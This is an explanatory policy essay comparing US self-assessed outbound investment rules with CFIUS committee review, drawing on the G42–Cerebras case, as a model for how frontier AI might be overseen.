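# Self-Assessed Investment Bans and Case-by-Case Committee Review: Two Models for Overseeing Frontier AI

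## How the United States came to control investment in two different ways

Investment control is the part of national security law that limits who may invest in which companies. Inbound control covers foreigners who buy into American businesses and might gain access to technology, personal data or infrastructure by doing so. Outbound control covers Americans who invest abroad and might give a foreign company benefits beyond money. The White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing Executive Order* (2023) lists these benefits as prestige, managerial help, introductions to suppliers and customers, and easier access to further financing. It also notes that export controls cover goods, software and technology that leave the country, but not an investment that helps a foreign company develop the same things in its own country.

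The United States uses nearly opposite methods to control foreign investment at home and American investment abroad. A committee of officials reviews foreign buyers' deals, while American investors read a regulation and decide for themselves whether it allows an investment. Designers of oversight for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) face a similar choice between having developers apply a published test to themselves and having officials judge each case.

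The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investment for national security risk. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975. Congress gave the President power to block deals in 1988, wrote the committee into statute in 2007, and widened its reach in the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), CFIUS reviews a small subset of inbound investment, mostly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Its officials examine these deals case by case and decide whether each may proceed and on what conditions, and the President can prohibit a deal.

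Treasury's outbound rule (31 CFR Part 850) has regulated American investment in sensitive technology in China, namely semiconductors, quantum information technology and AI, since 2 January 2025. Americans may not make deals classed as prohibited transactions. They may make notifiable transactions but must report them to Treasury, normally within 30 days after completion. The rule does not restrict other deals. The investor determines which class a deal belongs to and is responsible for any mistakes. Under this approach, called self-assessment, the regulated party applies the rule to its own case and acts on the result, and the government checks afterwards, if at all. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* (2024) notes that the Treasury office in charge is in the same bureau as CFIUS but has no interagency panel and does not screen deals in advance.

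### The committee that Congress did not create

A committee to review outbound investment was one of the first ideas. In 2018, some members of Congress wanted to include outbound provisions in FIRRMA. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress weakened or removed them because of business pressure and other policy considerations, and tightened export controls instead.

The idea came back in 2021 as the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act. Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn led the Senate version, and four House members introduced an identical bill that December, as reported in Fortnam's *House lawmakers intro companion outbound investment review bill* (2021). The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2021* (2021) proposed a Committee on National Critical Capabilities, chaired by the US Trade Representative, with members from twelve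 departments and offices. A company engaging in a covered transaction would have to notify the committee, which would then have 60 days to review whether the deal was likely to create an "unacceptable risk". The committee could also review unreported deals. The President would have a further 15 days to announce a decision and could suspend or prohibit the deal. The process broadly resembled that of CFIUS but covered outbound rather than inbound investment, and people in Washington called it "reverse CFIUS".

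The bill, however, covered far more than advanced technology. Its "national critical capabilities" included medicines, protective equipment, weapons components and the supply chains behind them. A decision to move production to a country of concern could be a covered transaction, even without any investment in a foreign company. The bill's fate is therefore weak evidence about committees in general, because Congress never took a final vote on a committee limited to technologies such as chips and AI.

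The House passed the bill in February 2022 as part of a larger competitiveness package, according to JD Supra's *Congress May Tighten Scrutiny of U.S. Investment in Foreign Technologies*, but Congress left it out of the CHIPS and Science Act that August. According to Gibson Dunn, this failure built support for action by the executive branch. House sponsors tried again with the *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2023*. In July 2023, senators voted 91 to 6 to attach a lighter measure, the Outbound Investment Transparency Act, to the annual defence bill, CSIS's *A New National Security Instrument* reports. Under it, investors would notify the government but would not need to wait for its approval. It did not become law either.

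### Why Treasury declined to review deals

President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President who has declared a national emergency regulate transactions with a foreign element. The order told Treasury to ban some investments and require notice of others. Treasury published its first outline of the rules the same day. Dechert's *The United States Establishes the Foundation for a New Outbound Investment Regime* told clients that this was not a reverse CFIUS, since no agency would approve deals and an investor therefore could not get a prohibited deal allowed by offering safeguards.

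Treasury confirmed this in July 2024, when it published the draft regulation. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's proposed *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) ruled out both case-by-case review and licensing, and left the investor to determine whether a transaction was prohibited, notifiable or outside the rule. Treasury does not explain that choice in the passage, so the reasons have to come from what officials said about the design as a whole.

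On the 2023 press call, officials spoke mostly about clarity. They said industry should be able to tell what was permitted, which would be "a great deal of investment", from what was not. They also wanted the programme to be narrow, a "small yard, high fence" in the phrase of the time, because the country still favoured open investment. The U.S. Department of the Treasury added in its final regulation, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), that pairing bans with notifications limited the effect on market participants while showing officials how much money was moving and where.

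Not all of these reasons bear on whether an investor or an official should judge a deal. Clear definitions help whoever applies them, including a committee, and a narrow scope would, if anything, have made a committee cheaper to run. Treasury wants to hear about the less sensitive deals because it wants information, but that doesn't settle who should judge the more sensitive ones. Only the point about market effects counts directly against a committee, because a review delays harmless deals along with dangerous ones, whereas an investor who can see that a deal is lawful may close it the same day.

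Staffing may also have mattered, though this is an inference. One commenter objected that the Treasury official in charge of investment security must, by statute, work principally on CFIUS. Treasury replied that the official still would, measured by budget, personnel and time. That would have been harder to argue if the same office had also run a second full review body.

Treasury issued the final rule on 28 October 2024 and kept the structure of the draft. An investor can get an official decision only by asking for an exemption on the ground that a particular deal serves the national interest.

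### From emergency order to statute

For its first year, the outbound rule depended on a declared emergency that the President had to renew annually. Congress changed that with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. The act places the programme in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also contains CFIUS's powers. Its provisions last seven years. Congress also expanded the list of countries of concern from China alone to include Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and added high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies.

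By this time Congress had several designs to choose from. The Congressional Research Service sorts the earlier bills into notification duties, bans on whole sectors, sanctions on particular companies, and case-by-case review. The COINS Act has elements of the first three but no case-by-case review. The executive branch had originally chosen not to use a review committee, and that choice is now written into law.

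The act moves the programme slightly towards official involvement. As the law firm Steptoe explains, Treasury must set up a process for investors to ask whether a planned deal is covered and receive a non-binding advisory opinion. Industry had asked for these opinions during the 2024 rulemaking, but Treasury refused. Treasury must also search systematically for deals that investors should have reported or were prohibited from making.

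The act gave Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to write new regulations. Treasury published its draft, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December 2026. The draft keeps the two classes of prohibited and notifiable transactions. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) describes it as a large expansion, with broad new bans in biotechnology and a flat ban on investment in AI systems where the present rule has technical thresholds. The draft would exempt deals of $50,000 or less, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). The current rule, Part 850, remains in force until the new Part 851 replaces it, and under the proposal it would still govern conduct that took place while it was in force.

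CFIUS still works under the powers it gained in 2018, but its procedures may change. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury asked the public about the Known Investor Program and ways to streamline reviews (*Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026).

### Two questions inside one contrast

How clear a rule is and who applies it are separate questions. Comparisons of the two regimes usually combine them, contrasting a clear ban that investors apply with a flexible judgement that officials make.

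The first question is how precise the test is. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, has its content settled before anyone acts. A standard, such as an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed, names a goal or a quality and leaves whoever decides each case to work out what it means there. The second question is whether the test is applied, before the act takes place, by the party that wants to act or by an official whose consent it needs. Either of them can apply a rule or a standard.

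| | The party applies the test | The government applies the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise rule** | Self-assessed income tax | Export licensing |
| **Open standard** | General duty of care | CFIUS review |

A taxpayer calculates the bill from published rates and definitions, files a return, and may be audited. An exporter classifies an item against a published list, much of it in technical parameters, and for many listed items needs permission to ship from a licensing officer, who has some discretion about the customer. Under a general duty of care, a factory owner must take reasonable precautions against harming others. Nobody approves the precautions beforehand, and a court may decide years later that they fell short. CFIUS members judge whether a particular buyer's purchase of a particular target poses a risk to national security, because CFIUS has no list that sorts safe purchases from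 unsafe ones.

The outbound rule works mainly like income tax, in that investors apply it to themselves. For example, it prohibits investment in a Chinese company that is developing an AI system trained with more than 10^25 computational operations. Two investors with the same facts should reach the same answer. But investors rarely start with the facts, and the rule makes them responsible for what a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have turned up. Treasury judges that inquiry on the totality of the circumstances. Commenters asked for fixed steps that would guarantee protection, but Treasury declined to provide them.

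Keeping the questions separate changes how one should read the arguments for each regime. The certainty that people credit to the outbound model comes largely from its definitions. If Congress had instead told investors to avoid any deal that posed an "unacceptable risk", the phrase from the 2021 bill, and left them to apply it, the regime would still be fully self-assessed but would offer very little certainty. Similarly, some complaints about CFIUS concern the vagueness of "national security", and others concern the wait for an official answer. A precise test would reduce the vagueness, but the parties would still have to wait.

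Four criteria matter in choosing among the boxes. Predictability is whether the parties can know the answer before they sign. Evasion covers deals that people restructure to avoid the test and deals they never report. Administrative load is the work of running the system, for companies and their lawyers as well as officials. Expertise is whether the person applying the test understands the technology well enough to get it right, and whether anyone revises the test when the technology changes. Predictability depends mostly on how precise the test is, and the division of the load mostly on who applies it. Evasion and expertise depend on both. A numerical test is easy to check but also easy to structure a deal around, and an official with wide discretion can keep up with a new technique only if someone in the office understands it.

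## The case for committee review and negotiated conditions

CFIUS has wide discretion over the outcome of a case, but the law sets the steps of the process and limits how long each may take. Most cases begin when the parties to a foreign investment choose to file. The CFIUS annual report for 2025 explains that filing is mandatory only for certain deals. Parties file voluntarily because a cleared deal normally gains a safe harbour, which means that neither the committee nor the President will review it again unless, for example, the parties misled officials or seriously breached a condition. If nobody files, the committee can open a review even after the deal closes.

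### From draft notice to decision

Suppose a foreign company wants to buy an American maker of industrial sensors. The two companies prepare a joint notice, a long-form filing that describes the deal, the buyer's owners, and what the target makes and for whom. They normally send CFIUS a draft first, and staff point out what is missing so the companies can add it before filing formally. The review period starts only when the committee accepts the notice. For a simpler deal, the companies can file a declaration, a short form that the committee must answer within 30 days, though it may respond by requesting a full notice.

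The committee then has 45 days to review the deal. Besides Treasury, the members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Members look for different risks in the same file. For the sensor maker, Defense might ask whether the products go into weapons, Energy whether power stations rely on them, and Justice whether the buyer's home government could demand customer data. If no member has an unresolved concern, CFIUS clears the deal.

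If the committee needs more time, it opens an investigation of up to 45 days. It also investigates deals that involve critical infrastructure or control by a foreign government, unless it determines that they will not impair national security. The statute allows one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances.

At the end the committee may clear the deal outright, sometimes because another law already deals with the concern. It may also clear the deal with a mitigation agreement, a binding set of conditions that it negotiates with the parties. If no conditions seem adequate, it may refer the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. The President can suspend or prohibit the purchase, or order the buyer to sell. The parties can also withdraw their notice, but only with the committee's consent. Some withdraw to abandon the deal, but many more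 refile, which restarts the deadlines and gives them more time to negotiate. Without a refiling, the stages take at most 120 days in total after the committee accepts the notice.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

CFIUS's regulations (31 CFR Part 800) require the committee to assess three things before it restricts a deal. Threat is the investor's intent and capability to harm national security. Vulnerability is any feature of the American business that someone could use to do harm, such as a place in the defence supply chain or a store of health records. Consequence is the damage that could reasonably follow if the investor exploited that vulnerability.

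A deal is risky only when all three are present. A sensor maker that supplies the Navy is vulnerable under any owner, but a buyer with no reason or means to exploit that position poses little risk. A wind farm normally raises few worries under any owner, because turbines offer few ways to do harm. But in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects in Oregon, apparently because they were close to a Navy training site.

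Congress has given the committee a list of factors to weigh, but nobody could apply the list as a test. The factors include domestic production for defence, effects on critical infrastructure and American technological leadership, and the record of the buyer's country on counter-terrorism and weapons proliferation. The last item lets the President or the committee add any other factor they think appropriate. A 2022 executive order gave further direction, including on investment trends across a whole industry, which are particularly hard to capture in a rule for single deals. A foreign group's first purchase of a small materials supplier may be harmless, while its fifth in the same supply chain could give it leverage over an industry, even if the fifth company looks exactly like the first.

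The government could still write a list. Under the outbound rule, Treasury roughly applies the committee's test in advance to a whole class of deals. It presumes a threat wherever a company has the specified ties to a country of concern, and it uses the company's technology to decide whether the consequences are serious enough for a ban or only a reporting requirement. This works when officials would reach the same answer for nearly every deal in the class.

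Foreign buyers of American companies are a much more mixed group. From 2023 to 2025, CFIUS counted 87 notices with Chinese acquirers, 61 with acquirers from the United Arab Emirates, 60 from Japan and 43 from Canada. A country list cannot separate risky Emirati buyers from harmless ones, so it would either block both or admit both. CFIUS does use lists to decide which businesses deserve closer attention, and it defines "critical technologies" largely by reference to export control lists. But officials cannot tell from such a list whether a particular buyer is safe.

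### How a mitigation agreement works

The committee may ask for conditions only after it has analyzed the case and found a risk that justifies them. It then proposes terms, which the parties can accept, negotiate or refuse. The committee has more leverage, because it can impose conditions or, if talks fail, refer the case to the President. But the parties know their business better than the officials do, and they may be able to suggest an equally protective safeguard that costs them less.

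CFIUS gives a long list of the terms it used in 2025. The main ones fall into groups according to the concern they answer.

| Concern | Terms in use in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technology leaving the company | Limits on sharing intellectual property and technical information; separate computer networks; access to sensitive facilities for authorised people only |
| Foreign influence over management | A security committee, proxy agreement or voting trust; a government-approved director or board observer; limits on communication with the investor |
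| Exposure of data | Notice to the government, and no objection from it, before the company moves its data storage; approved vendors only |
| Loss of supply to the government | Guaranteed supply for a set period; consultation before the company drops a business line |
| A growing foreign stake | Official approval before the buyer gains more shares or rights |

Under a proxy agreement or a voting trust, government-approved representatives vote the buyer's shares, so the buyer keeps its financial interest but gives up much of its control. For the sensor maker, an agreement might let the foreign parent collect the profits but bar the parent's engineers from the design files for the Navy's products. A government-approved security officer would control visits, keep records and report suspected violations.

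Treasury assigns agencies to monitor every agreement. Since 2019 it has always named itself and at least one other agency, usually one with a direct interest in the risk. Monitors first meet the company to settle what the terms mean, then read its periodic reports, question its security staff and commission or review outside audits. They can also inspect the company's sites. CFIUS reports 40 site visits in 2025, in which officials interviewed executives and ordinary staff, examined records and systems, and checked physical and electronic access controls. At the end of that year, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions.

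When monitors find a breach, they first work with the company to repair it, and many breaches bring no penalty. More serious ones can lead to a fine. A material breach can also end the deal's safe harbour, so that the committee may review the deal again and the President may eventually order a sale. The threat of a forced sale gives the buyer much of its reason to comply, since a buyer that has spent years integrating a company would lose far more from a sale than from most fines.

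CFIUS attaches conditions to a small share of the deals it reviews. It used mitigation agreements to clear 15 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, or about 7 percent. Parties withdrew and refiled 37 notices within the year, so the 207 notices covered about 170 separate deals, and nearly 9 percent of those deals were cleared with conditions.

In total, the committee adopted measures for 25 notices. These included agreements to address the remaining risk from two abandoned deals, temporary conditions on five others while the parties finished abandoning them, and interim protections during two reviews. Presidential orders prohibited two purchases and required the buyers to divest. Parties abandoned ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could not find adequate conditions or the parties rejected those it proposed. Negotiation therefore sometimes fails, and the committee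 does not accept conditions it considers inadequate just to reach an agreement.

### G42's stake in Cerebras

When the committee reviewed a stake in the AI chip maker Cerebras, it dealt with a buyer that a simple list would probably have misclassified. Cerebras, a California company, designs unusually large chips for training and running AI models. In May 2024 it agreed to sell G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi, 22,851,296 preferred shares at $14.66 each, or about $335 million, subject to CFIUS approval. Cerebras disclosed the terms that August in a draft registration statement for a stock market listing.

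G42 was also the main customer of the chip maker Cerebras. The *Risk Factors* section of Cerebras' September 2024 prospectus put G42's share of revenue at 83 percent in 2023 and 87 percent in the first half of 2024. G42 had committed to buy $1.43 billion of products and services, and would get an option to buy more shares at a discount if it placed further large orders.

The committee's analysis is confidential, but it was probably concerned more that technology might pass through G42 to China than about the Emirati government, which is an American partner. CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025) notes that G42's past ties to China had already drawn scrutiny in Washington. But the company had begun to change. According to NBC Miami, Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, welcomed its reduced investment in Chinese companies in 2024. A committee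 can consider such a change while a case is open, whereas a list would first have to be amended.

Under the contract, if CFIUS had not approved the purchase by 28 February 2025, Cerebras would create non-voting securities for G42 with otherwise identical rights, which G42 could convert into ordinary shares if approval came later. Before that date, the companies amended the joint notice they had filed so that G42's shares would be non-voting from the start, and argued that the deal should no longer require a review. In September 2024 they asked to withdraw the notice, according to XM's *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay*.

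Their argument relied on the limits of the committee's jurisdiction. CFIUS can review deals that give a foreigner control of an American business. It can also review smaller stakes in companies with critical technologies, but only if they give the investor a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a role in important decisions. Nonvoting shares make it easier to argue that a deal grants none of these. But the companies could not end the case on their own, because withdrawal requires the committee's consent. In October CFIUS was still considering the request.

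The review was still open on 25 March 2025. CP24 reports that the stake had seemed close to approval late in 2024, but the new administration had not yet filled key posts. On 31 March Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). Bloomberg Law describes this as the government signing off, while EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* emphasises that buying non-voting shares did not require the committee's clearance.

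G42 does not seem to have completed the purchase. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reports that Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor by December 2025. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records a gain of $363.3 million in the second quarter of 2025, when an obligation to sell certain Series F shares ended. This is consistent with a cancelled sale to G42, though the passage does not name the buyer. Cerebras withdrew its listing plans in 2025 and went public in May 2026, according to Fortune's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026).

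The case is fairly good evidence for judging deals one at a time. A ban by country would have missed G42, and a ban on all foreign stakes in AI chip companies would have stopped many investors who had no such history. The case also shows that the two models differ in who decides when a matter is settled. Under self-assessment, the companies' conclusion that non-voting shares fell outside the rules would have settled it in September 2024, though they would have borne the risk of being wrong. CFIUS kept the case open for another six months.

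This example is much weaker evidence for negotiated conditions. The idea of non-voting shares came from the parties' own contract, and outsiders cannot tell whether the committee wanted the change or asked for anything else. G42 also remained the source of most of the company's revenue after giving up its votes, which may have given it more influence than a stake of just over 5 percent. There is no public information on whether the extra six months protected anything.

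### Why supporters want a committee

Supporters of case-by-case review value it mainly because a committee can tailor its decision to each deal. CFIUS describes its task as judging risk "in light of the specific facts and circumstances related to the transaction". Any published threshold will ban some harmless deals and allow some dangerous ones, and a committee gives parties to the harmless deals someone to whom they can explain the difference. In 2025 CFIUS adopted no measures for 182 of the 207 notices, although parties had withdrawn some of these and were still negotiating.

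Supporters also argue that committee review can draw on classified intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence is a non-voting member of the committee and must by law analyse the threat that a notified deal poses. A company's lawyers can search ownership records and ask questions, but they cannot discover that a buyer's minority shareholder works with a foreign intelligence service if that fact appears only in a classified report. Publishing the names of dangerous buyers, as the government does in other programmes, would alert those buyers that American agencies are watching, and a new shell company could replace a named one within weeks.

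Parties to a review cannot respond to evidence that is kept secret from them. Ralls sued over its wind farms, and in 2014 a federal appeals court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond. The ruling made the process fairer, but the classified evidence remained secret, so the more a case relies on intelligence, the less of it the parties can contest.

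The third argument for committee review is that officials can negotiate conditions. If they could only approve or block an investment, they would have to accept its risks or lose its benefits. An agreement can address the risks while keeping the benefits. If the only concern about a foreign buyer is its access to one laboratory, blocking its purchase of the entire company makes little sense when locking the laboratory and separating its network would prevent that access. Supporters could add that the outbound rule does not offer this option for ordinary deals.

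The members of Congress who backed the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act wanted similar judgement for investment and production leaving the country. The breadth of their bill helps explain why, since no technical threshold could separate dangerous moves of medicine production from harmless ones. Moving an antibiotic factory abroad matters far more if it is the country's last than if five others remain. Investments in foreign AI companies also vary, because an investor who only sends money helps a company less than one who also recruits engineers and introduces customers. A committee could allow an investment on the condition that the investor provides only money.

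The argument for conditions is somewhat weaker for investments abroad, however. When CFIUS restricts access to a laboratory in Ohio, its monitors can visit to check compliance, which they could not count on doing in Shenzhen. An outbound committee could check the American investor's emails, board seats and staff travel, but would have little way of knowing how the Chinese company used what it received. The case for an outbound committee therefore rests more on judgement and intelligence than on mitigation agreements, at least where the worry is what happens inside the foreign company.

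### Whether officials can enforce the conditions

Critics of mitigation object that a company's promises are worth little if the government can't check them. The 2025 figures give this objection some support, since monitors made 40 site visits for 234 agreements and sets of conditions, or about one visit for every six. If visits were spread evenly, each company would get one roughly every six years. Between visits, officials depend on company reports, security officers and outside auditors. CFIUS evidently sees a danger in this, because its agreements include terms requiring monitors and auditors to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest.

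Some conditions are also much easier to check than others. An inspector can see whether a server is in the United States or whether two networks connect, but nobody can reliably tell whether an engineer described a manufacturing process to a colleague from the parent company over dinner. A fine or a forced sale may deter further breaches, but it cannot take back technical knowledge that has already been shared.

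Defenders can reply that FIRRMA, the 2018 statute, already requires CFIUS to consider whether an agreement will be effective and whether officials can verify and monitor compliance before relying on it. If they cannot, the right answer is to refuse the deal, and the seven deals that parties abandoned over conditions in 2025 suggest that the committee or the parties sometimes conclude that no workable agreement exists. Defenders can also say that critics compare agreements with perfect protection, when the realistic alternatives are a ban on the deal or approval with no protection. This is a good reply for physical and organisational safeguards, but it is less convincing for limits on what people may tell one another, because even a diligent monitor may not notice a breach.

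A second objection comes from the executive branch. President Trump's America First Investment Policy, a memorandum of 21 February 2025, said the administration would stop using overly bureaucratic, complex and open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries. It favored concrete actions that a company could complete within a set time over compliance duties with no end date. Anyone designing a new system around negotiated conditions has to account for the government's growing wariness of them.

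But the policy did not end their use. CFIUS terminated 23 agreements and conditions in 2025 and still had 234 in force at the end of the year. The terms it adopted that year included continuing duties such as annual reports, independent audits and limits on communication. It also adopted an agreement after reviewing again a deal that a presidential order had prohibited earlier in 2025. This appears to be Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, which President Biden blocked in January and President Trump allowed in June. The agreement in that case gave the government a "golden share" with a continuing veto over some of the company's decisions. Japan is an ally, so the agreement did not contradict the policy's strongest language, but it does show that officials still found lasting conditions useful.

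The policy's effect on the case for a committee depends on the kind of risk. A buyer can sell a sensitive division or move a database by a fixed date, and nobody needs to monitor the buyer's compliance after that. But a duty to stay away from the Navy's design files lasts as long as the buyer owns the sensor maker. If officials stopped accepting ongoing duties like this, they would have to refuse such deals or allow them without protection, and the committee would lose much of its advantage over a published ban.

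## The case for combining the two models

A regime can also combine self-assessment with committee review, by applying published rules to deals that look alike and having officials decide the deals whose particular facts matter. Both American regimes have moved toward this combination. Congress and Treasury have given officials several ways to answer part of the outbound investor's question of whether the ban covers a deal, and CFIUS uses published criteria to decide who must file.

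Self-assessment can go wrong in ways that need different remedies. If an investor does not know what a phrase in the regulation means, an advisory opinion can help. If the investor understands the regulation but does not know what a company in Shenzhen is developing, a government list can help. If the investor knows that a deal is banned but believes the ban does the United States more harm than good, the investor can seek an exemption.

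### Exemptions from the ban

The outbound investment rule contains a small version of the case-by-case review model. Suppose an American manufacturer wants to buy into a Chinese maker of advanced chips because no other supplier can provide a part that the Pentagon needs. The rule bans the deal, but the manufacturer can request a national interest exemption, which the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* describes as a decision made "on a case-by-case basis".

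Under US Treasury's *National interest exemption*, the Treasury Secretary consults Commerce, State and other agencies and weighs all the circumstances, including American supply chains, production for national defence, technological leadership, and how stopping the deal would affect national security. The Secretary can attach binding conditions. US Treasury's *Considerations and Guidelines Related to a Request for Determination* asks applicants for much of what a CFIUS notice contains, such as the target's technology, managers and customers, and any safeguards the investor has planned.

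But the exemption is much narrower than a CFIUS review. Treasury expects to grant it "only in exceptional circumstances", and the regulation sets no deadline for an answer. CFIUS clears a deal when it finds no unresolved risk, whereas the considerations for an exemption mostly concern what the United States would lose without the deal, so an investor who can show only that a deal is harmless would probably not qualify.

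Any power to exempt one company from a ban invites lobbying, and a well-connected firm may win an exemption that its competitors cannot get. The COINS Act largely keeps Treasury's existing power to grant exemptions, according to the law firm Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). Under the U.S. Code, Treasury must now notify congressional committees within five business days of issuing an exemption. This makes favouritism easier to spot, although Congress learns of each exemption only after Treasury has issued it.

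### Advisory opinions

For more ordinary doubts, the COINS Act requires Treasury to issue advisory opinions to investors. The law firm Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that investors will be able to ask about deals in prohibited technologies, and that Treasury can answer in confidence or publish anonymised guidance.

Published guidance would help more investors than confidential answers, which would mostly benefit the large investors who ask most often. For example, a fund might ask whether a company that has adapted another firm's AI model is "developing" an AI system. Publishing the answer would help every investor with the same question. Over several years, published answers could also make the regulation more precise without an amendment.

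A non-binding opinion gives an investor much less protection than the safe harbour that follows CFIUS clearance, though in practice Treasury would probably struggle to justify penalising an investor who had disclosed everything and followed its advice. A more serious limit is that Treasury has to rely on the investor's account of the facts. It can explain how the rule treats a model trained with a certain amount of computation, but the investor still has to find out how much the company used.

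The process could also become a form of advance screening, which Congress chose not to create. If lawyers tell every cautious client to ask first, many investors will wait for Treasury's answer before closing, but they would have neither CFIUS's statutory deadlines nor a binding decision.

### Should the government name the companies?

Fund managers wanted officials to settle the factual question as well. In its comments on Treasury's first outline, the Investment Company Institute (2023), a trade group for investment funds, urged the government to issue a list of covered foreign persons, meaning the companies whose ties to a country of concern and work on a listed technology bring a deal under the rule. It pointed out that a sanctions programme already named Chinese military companies whose publicly traded securities raised security concerns.

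Patrick McHenry, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee in 2023 and 2024, supported this position. He opposed restrictions on whole sectors and wanted the government to sanction particular Chinese companies instead. The argument is partly about fairness, since the government can find out more about these companies than investors can and so should name the dangerous ones rather than leave investors to guess. A list would also give every investor the same answer and leave the rest of the Chinese market open.

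Officials also produce a list of this kind through case-by-case review, but they review companies instead of deals. They judge each company once, using evidence that investors cannot see, and every investor then applies the result. This is probably the best argument for lists, because self-assessing investors get some of the benefit of the committee's intelligence without each having to wait for a review.

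The main objection is that a list does not cover new subsidiaries. A listed chip designer could move its engineers and designs into a company it registered last week, and investors could lawfully buy shares in that company until officials found and listed it. The government can partly close this gap by extending a listing to any company the listed company owns. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, did this in September 2025 for foreign affiliates at least 50 percent owned by companies on two of its lists. That November, it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

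An ownership rule brings back some of the guesswork, since investors must again trace who owns whom. It also misses a start-up founded by a listed company's former engineers if that company owns no shares in it. This is a serious weakness for a programme concerned with venture capital, because venture investors look for companies too young to be on any list and often supply the managerial help and introductions that worried officials. A test based on what a company does can apply to the start-up as soon as it begins the covered work.

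The outbound programme is therefore right to combine its test of activities with lists of named companies. An investment in a Chinese company that packages ordinary chips is normally notifiable. But according to the law firm Pillsbury's *Treasury Outbound Investment Final Rule*, it is prohibited if the company is on Commerce's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties, or on certain other military and sanctions lists. The outbound rule does not apply to a listed company that does no covered work, such as a shipping firm, though other laws may restrict dealings with it.

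The October 2026 proposal would rely more on naming specific companies. The law firm WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the proposal would also ban deals that investors would otherwise only have to report, if the target is on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies. Rhodium Group adds that the ban would apply even if only an affiliate or subsidiary of the target were listed, so a listed parent could not avoid it by creating a new company. The list would make little difference for AI, because the proposal would ban those investments anyway. It would matter more for older chipmaking equipment, where investors would have to drop deals with listed companies but could go ahead with others if they reported them.

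Congress has also allowed for something closer to what the fund managers requested. Mondaq's *2026 NDAA Updates to Outbound Investment Rule* notes that Treasury "may establish" a public database of covered foreign persons, though under the law it would be non-exhaustive. Investors would know that the rule applies to a listed company, but they would still have to investigate companies that aren't listed. Some would probably treat a missing name as clearance anyway, so a poorly maintained database could make compliance worse.

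### Published criteria inside CFIUS

CFIUS began by relying on officials' judgement and has since added rules, mostly about who has to file and how. Filing is mandatory for certain investments in American businesses that make or develop critical technologies. It is also mandatory when state-backed buyers make some purchases of businesses with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

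The regulations turn these categories into fairly mechanical tests. For a technology company, the main question is whether it would need an American export authorisation to send its technology to the investor. For a state-backed buyer, the duty generally applies if the buyer acquires at least 25 percent of the votes and a foreign government holds at least 49 percent of the buyer. The parties apply these tests themselves, and CFIUS relies on what they stipulated in counting 51 of the 140 declarations it assessed in 2025 as mandatory. Self-assessment thus determines whether many deals reach the committee, where officials decide what happens to them.

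Parties with a simple case can file a declaration, a short form that the committee assesses within 30 days, whether filing is mandatory or voluntary.

| Year | Declarations | Cleared | Full notice requested | No conclusion reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 109 | 83 | 20 | 6 |
| 2024 | 116 | 91 | 17 | 7 |
| 2025 | 140 | 92 | 36 | 11 |

The share of declarations that CFIUS cleared fell from 78 percent in 2024 to 66 percent in 2025, while its requests for a full notice more than doubled. It is unclear from the figures whether officials became stricter or parties used the short form for harder cases. A quarter of the parties that filed declarations in 2025 had to start again with a full notice. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) concludes that a declaration may speed up a low-risk deal but can lengthen the process for a sensitive one.

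Many parties already seem to know this. Chinese investors filed 33 notices in 2025 but only five declarations, the short form, presumably because they expected a longer examination. The short form works best when parties can predict how officials will see their deal, so it also depends on a kind of self-assessment, even though the test they are predicting is open-ended.

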